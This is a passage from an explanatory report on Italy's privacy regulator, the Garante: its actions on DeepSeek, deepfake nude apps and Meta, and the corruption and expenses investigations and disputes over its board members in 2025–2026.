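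The manoeuvre would be harder in practice. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary was recognised almost eleven months after it was incorporated, and a similar delay would give other authorities time to finish their cases. DeepSeek would also have to drop its claim that the GDPR does not apply to it, and it would be putting staff and assets within reach of a European authority. The new lead authority could still act against any practice that continued, such as storing Europeans' data in China.

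The Garante's January 2025 order against DeepSeek would probably survive a legal challenge, because the board adopted it when the company had no EU office. But a fine at the end of the open inquiry would be vulnerable to such a challenge.

### Fake nude images

In October 2025, the Garante imposed a provisional limitation on the "undressing" app Clothoff after media reports about victims of fake nudes. Most of the victims were women, including entertainers and politicians, and some were children. The Garante does not appear to have since announced a fine or any further measure against the app's operator, which is in the British Virgin Islands. As with DeepSeek, the order depends on a distant company's willingness to obey. The Garante also found many other platforms that can produce realistic fakes of real people.

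The Garante's warning to users of services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff covered both making and sharing fakes of people without their consent. The Garante told the providers to build data protection into their services, but it addressed the formal warning to users. The one-stop-shop may help to explain this choice. Ireland's authority leads on OpenAI and has handled Grok's use of Europeans' posts, so the Garante has little power to order changes to those chatbots by itself. It can still warn users in Italy, wherever the company has its office.

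The problem worsened in early 2026 with images made by Grok, according to Punto Informatico's *Relazione annuale Garante Privacy*. The Garante also passes cases to prosecutors, who can pursue the people responsible for the images. It reported 65 possible crimes to them in 2025, up from 16 the year before. Of the 65, 54 involved sharing sexually explicit images or videos without consent.

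## What are the board members accused of, and how have they answered?

The accusations against the board first came from *Report*, an investigative programme on the public television channel Rai 3. In October and November 2025 it broadcast a series of episodes about how the Garante's board members spent public money and reached their decisions. Rome prosecutors then opened a criminal investigation, and the Court of Auditors, which pursues officials who waste public money, started its own case. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether any member did anything wrong.

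### What *Report* broadcast

*Report* and the Garante were already in conflict. In December 2024 the programme aired a recording of a private conversation between Gennaro Sangiuliano, a former culture minister, and his wife about blocking a consultancy contract. On 23 October 2025 the Garante imposed a €150,000 fine over the broadcast. Three days later *Report* showed footage of Ghiglia entering the headquarters of Brothers of Italy the day before the fine. *Controversy over the Garante della Privacy* (Pace, 2025) says the programme claimed that he met Arianna Meloni, a party leader and the prime minister's sister, and that the meeting was meant to persuade him to vote for the fine.

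Ghiglia agreed that he had been there but said he had gone to discuss an editorial matter with Italo Bocchino, who runs the newspaper *Il Secolo d'Italia*, and had only greeted Arianna Meloni. On 2 November he formally asked *Report* not to air its next episode, complaining that it used illegally obtained messages from his office. *Report* called the request an attempt to gag it and aired the episode. One of the messages read "Tomorrow I go to Arianna's". This is hard to reconcile with a passing greeting, but the quoted words do not mention the fine. The programme's claim that the visit influenced his vote remains unproven.

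In its 9 November episode, *Report* claimed that the board had reduced a fine on Meta over its first smart glasses, the Ray-Ban Stories, and might have cost the state tens of millions of euros. Pietro Paolo Gilardino writes in *Independence as Immunity* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the case could have led to a fine of €44 million, but the Garante cut the amount sharply and then dropped the fine altogether because the time limit had expired. Some press reports refer to a €44 million fine and others to a missing one. Both descriptions make sense if the €44 million fine was proposed but never became final.

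*Report* also accused individual members of conflicts of interest. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor, Ghiglia* (2025), the programme claimed that about a dozen clients of E-Lex, the law firm Scorza founded in 2011 and later left, had cases pending before the Garante. It also questioned Stanzione's relations with Link Campus University and with the family of Sangiuliano's lawyers. Ghiglia replied that *Report* took "a piece of truth" and twisted it. Scorza later denied any responsibility, though he called the journalists' work useful. Stanzione said little except that he was calm, and Cerrina Feroni seems to have answered only through the board's joint statements.

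The board denied a claim by *Report* and the newspaper *Il Fatto Quotidiano* that all four members had entered the Garante's offices on 1 November with outsiders who stayed all night. In a press release of 29 November, Garante Privacy (2025) replied that only Scorza had gone in that day, alone, at about eleven in the morning, and that he had left within minutes and could prove it. The board also denied authorising anyone to "sweep" the offices and threatened legal action.

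### The request for staff emails

The broadcasts relied on leaked internal messages. On 4 November the secretary general, Angelo Fanizza, asked the head of the IT department to urgently extract data from the staff's email, remote connections and shared folders, according to a confidential document that *Report* described. The head of IT security told the staff about the request and called it unlawful. The staff then held a meeting and voted unanimously to demand that the whole board resign.

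Fanizza, an administrative judge who had held the post for only about six weeks, resigned that evening. The board replaced him with Luigi Montuori, a manager at the authority. It said it had nothing to do with the request, and pointed out that an employer who looks at such data may be breaking privacy law.

*Report* then aired a recording from a meeting between staff and board, in which Fanizza said he had not acted on his own. Ghiglia answered that the board had asked Fanizza to investigate the leak, but only by lawful means, and had learned of his letter at the meeting. In both accounts, the board asked for a search for the source of the leak. It is still unclear, even from the recording, whether any member knew how Fanizza meant to carry it out.

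Fanizza has since become a witness for the prosecution. Ottopagine's *Garante Privacy, la Corte dei conti indaga sulle spese del collegio* (2026) reports that he told investigators he had found some expenses recorded only as "ready meals", without full receipts.

### The criminal investigation

All four board members are under investigation for embezzlement and corruption. On 15 January 2026 the finance police searched the Garante's headquarters (Roberti and Jones, 2026, *Italy's privacy watchdog, scourge of US big tech, hit by corruption probe*, Reuters). The police seized documents and the suspects' phones and computers.

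The embezzlement allegation is that they claimed expenses for purposes unrelated to their office, and misused an official car. When they carried out the searches, the prosecutors had not yet worked out the total. L'Unione Sarda's *From the butcher to the hairdresser* lists several items from the search warrant and the investigation:

- about €6,000 of meat over three years, and visits to a hairdresser;
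- entertainment and management costs that reached €400,000 in 2024, with money going on five-star hotels, business dinners, laundry and fitness;
- a trip to a G7 meeting in Tokyo in 2023, officially reported at €34,000, which internal sources put at more than €80,000, half of it for flights;
- Ghiglia's alleged use of the official car to visit a party's headquarters.

Investigators are also looking at Stanzione's flat in central Rome. The rent rose, or was about to rise, from €2,900 to €3,700 a month, and a company owned by his daughters appears to run a bed and breakfast nearby. Cimmarusti reports in *Searches at the Garante della Privacy* that investigators were still checking whether either property was connected to his expenses.

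Some of this spending may have an innocent explanation. The Garante has reason to attend international meetings, and members who live outside Rome need somewhere to stay. Ottopagine reports that the money spent on hairdressing was later paid back, although repayment does not show whether the original claim was honest. Investigators say the board's costs rose by 46% between 2021 and 2024, but some increase was to be expected because the pandemic restricted travel in 2021.

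A comparison that starts before the pandemic is less favourable to the authority. Cottarelli and Ferraro (2026), in *Le crescenti spese delle Autorità Amministrative Indipendenti*, found that the Garante's spending grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, against 43% for Italy's independent authorities as a whole. However, they link the general growth to staff costs, so the 66% figure is weak evidence about the board's own expenses.

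The corruption allegation concerns ITA Airways, Italy's national airline. The Garante had found irregularities in how the company monitored communications and kept its data processing records. Prosecutors allege that the four members gave the airline a purely formal penalty and received executive-class loyalty cards worth €6,000 each. They also note that the airline's data protection officer in 2022 and 2023 belonged to E-Lex, where Scorza's wife is still a partner. To prove corruption, prosecutors would have to show that the cards were connected to the penalty decision.

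The role of the Meta case is less clear. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor* places it at the centre of the investigation together with ITA Airways. Prima Pagina News (2026) reported that Sigfrido Ranucci, who presents *Report*, made a similar claim on social media on the day of the searches. The search warrant mentions the Meta case, but the corruption charge quoted in the press names only ITA Airways.

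The decisions under scrutiny include none of the Garante's actions on ChatGPT, Replika or DeepSeek. The one on Meta's smart glasses comes closest to AI, since Meta is also an AI company. But the warrant describes the problem as the privacy of wearers and the people around them, and does not seem to mention AI.

### One member resigns

On the day of the searches, Stanzione told reporters that he was "absolutely serene" and would not say whether he would step down. The Five Star Movement, which had helped to elect the board, called for him to resign, but he stayed.

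Scorza resigned soon afterwards, between 16 and 29 January. Until the day before, he had said he would stay. His resignation statement is undated, but it refers to a video from the previous day in which he answered the allegations, and by 29 January the board was meeting without him. He probably resigned early in that period, because he wrote that calm had returned soon after the events and that he had then changed his mind.

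Scorza wrote that he was absolutely certain he bore no responsibility. He said he was leaving because the Garante needed public trust to do its work, and its staff deserved every effort to win that trust back. He called his departure right for the institution but unjust in substance. He criticised sensational coverage, social media algorithms and politicians seeking easy attention, but did not blame the journalists or the magistrates. His argument for leaving also applies to his three colleagues, who faced the same investigation and stayed.

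### Disputes over expenses, pay and seats

In June 2026 two other courts dealt with the board members' expenses. *Report* had asked the Garante for documents including records of its leaders' spending since September 2020, and had received only summary tables for entertainment expenses. The regional administrative court of Lazio ordered the Garante to hand over the detailed records for 2024, including credit card statements, as Punto Informatico's *Report può vedere le spese del Garante della privacy* explains. The judges said that totals alone do not show how officials use public money. They rejected *Report*'s three other requests, about the official car, consultancy contracts and recruitment. The Garante replied that the ruling confirmed its conduct on three of the four points, and that it would consider appealing the fourth.

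In the same month, the Court of Auditors' prosecutors accused all four original members of costing the state about €11,000 in 2021. La Repubblica's *Garante privacy, la Corte dei conti contesta "spese pazze"* reported the case on 9 June. Some of the money went on taxis, with receipts that often did not show the route or purpose of the trip, and some on Stanzione's purchases at a well-known Roman butcher's shop. The members had not yet presented their defence. The sum is small because the claim covers only one year, the last before the time limit ran out. Claims for later years may follow. This is a civil claim for lost public money, so a ruling against the members would not be a criminal conviction.

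On 11 November the Rome edition of *Corriere della Sera* reported that the authority was discussing pay rises of up to €50,000 (excerpted in Zazoom's *Garante della privacy si apre il caso sulla proposta di aumento*, 2026). The newspaper said people at the authority would be awarding the rises to themselves, and criticised its managers as well as the board. It is not clear who proposed the rises or whether anyone approved them.

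The other quarrel was about who should sit on the next board. In November 2025, Nicola Bernardi, president of the privacy professionals' association Federprivacy, launched a survey on keeping politicians off it. A former local delegate of the association accused him of running a political campaign to win a seat. *Il Fatto Quotidiano* reported the exchange on 7 October 2026, and also reported that a "like" from Ghiglia had appeared on social media and then disappeared, according to Zazoom's *Basta politici nel collegio del Garante?* (2026).

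The *Corriere* article also described the criminal investigation of all four as still open. As of December 2026, prosecutors do not appear to have asked a judge to send anyone to trial or to close the case.

### Why politicians cannot simply dismiss the board

In November 2025 the opposition demanded a new board, and a senior figure in Brothers of Italy replied that his party was happy to dissolve any body the left had appointed. The board stayed in place because neither side could remove it. Meloni said that the government could not dissolve the board and that the decision lay with the board's members, QdNapoli reported. Parliament elects the members, but the election rules include no procedure for recalling them. The GDPR allows a member's dismissal only for serious misconduct or if the member no longer meets the conditions for the job, and an open investigation does not establish either.

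Parliament could pass a new law, and Meloni said she was willing to discuss one. But in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary for ending its data protection commissioner's term early by replacing him with a new authority. *Sull'indipendenza del Garante Privacy* concludes from this ruling that an Italian reform should leave the current board's term intact. A law that took effect when the term ends in July 2027 would avoid the problem.

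Gilardino made the main argument against this arrangement in an essay that Verfassungsblog published six days after the searches. He says that the rules protecting the authority from outside pressure have also protected its members from scrutiny, and that criminal law applies only after the damage is done. He also warns of "silent corruption", in which an authority works so slowly that a case expires, sparing the company just as a bribe would. He proposes a European ombudsman to examine the conduct and finances of data protection authorities, and compulsory peer reviews with independent audits. Neither would cover the authorities' decisions on privacy.

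The word "immunity" goes too far, because within eight months of the first broadcast the police had searched the Garante's offices, a court had ordered it to open its accounts, and the Court of Auditors' prosecutors had brought a claim. Gilardino also treats the allegations as evidence that the system has failed, although no court has tested them. If accusations were enough to remove a regulator, a government could get rid of one it disliked by encouraging a scandal. That is a real danger for an authority that supervises ministries as well as companies and whose members are already close to political parties.

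His complaint about timing is stronger. The auditors did not get to the 2021 expenses until 2026, and *Report* had to go to court for credit card records that a public body could have published every year. Regular outside audits would have caught any improper spending earlier, or cleared the members. Such audits would not threaten the Garante's independence, because they would give politicians no power over its decisions.

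### The €805 million fine on Meta

The three remaining members kept working, and Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 29 gennaio 2026* (2026) shows that they took a decision two weeks after the searches. In November they fined Meta's Irish company €805 million, more than fifty times the annulled fine on OpenAI. Politico Europe called it the highest fine in the authority's history, according to La Veduta's *Meta multata per 805 milioni* (2026).

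The case concerns Facebook's Android app, which since 2023 has had a feature that looks through the photos and videos on a user's phone and suggests some to post. The Garante found that Meta asked for access through a single permission covering several features, with a vague notice about enabling "other functions", and that the suggestions were on by default. Full permission let the app read the whole photo library, usually permanently, and neither the user nor the Garante could check what the app actually used. imgpress' *Facebook* (2026) sets out these findings.

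Meta argued that the case belonged to the Irish authority. OpenAI had won its case in March with the same kind of objection, but the Garante rejected Meta's because the case against Meta relied on a different law. Article 122 of the Italian privacy code, which implements the EU's ePrivacy directive, requires consent before a company reads information stored on someone's device, even if the information never leaves the device and nobody suffers harm. The directive has no one-stop-shop rule, so the Garante could act against a company based in Ireland. The Garante can use Article 122 to avoid the limits of the GDPR only where a service accesses a user's device, so the article would not have helped with OpenAI's use of text from the web to train ChatGPT.

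The fine equals about 0.47% of the Meta group's worldwide turnover. In setting it, the Garante considered the roughly 20 million Android users in Italy, a 2019 decision against the company, and Meta's poor cooperation. It gave Meta some credit for changing the app, but found that the changes came late and reached only people who updated it. Meta has sixty days to ask for separate consent and to switch the feature off by default, even for people who had already granted the permission.

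The timing gives only limited support to the idea that the board imposed the fine to prove it was tough, as prosecutors examine how it treated Meta in an earlier case. The inquiry that led to the fine began in July 2025, after a tip-off from a consumer centre in Bolzano and before *Report*'s broadcasts, although the board set the amount long after them. A severe decision in 2026 also cannot show why the board was lenient in the glasses case, if it was.

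The fine does not concern AI. The inquiry did not examine whether Meta trains AI on the photos, which the company denies, as Sky TG24's *Garante* (2026) also reported. The Garante has reserved the right to look separately at a feature launched in 2026 that processes photos from users' phones in the cloud.
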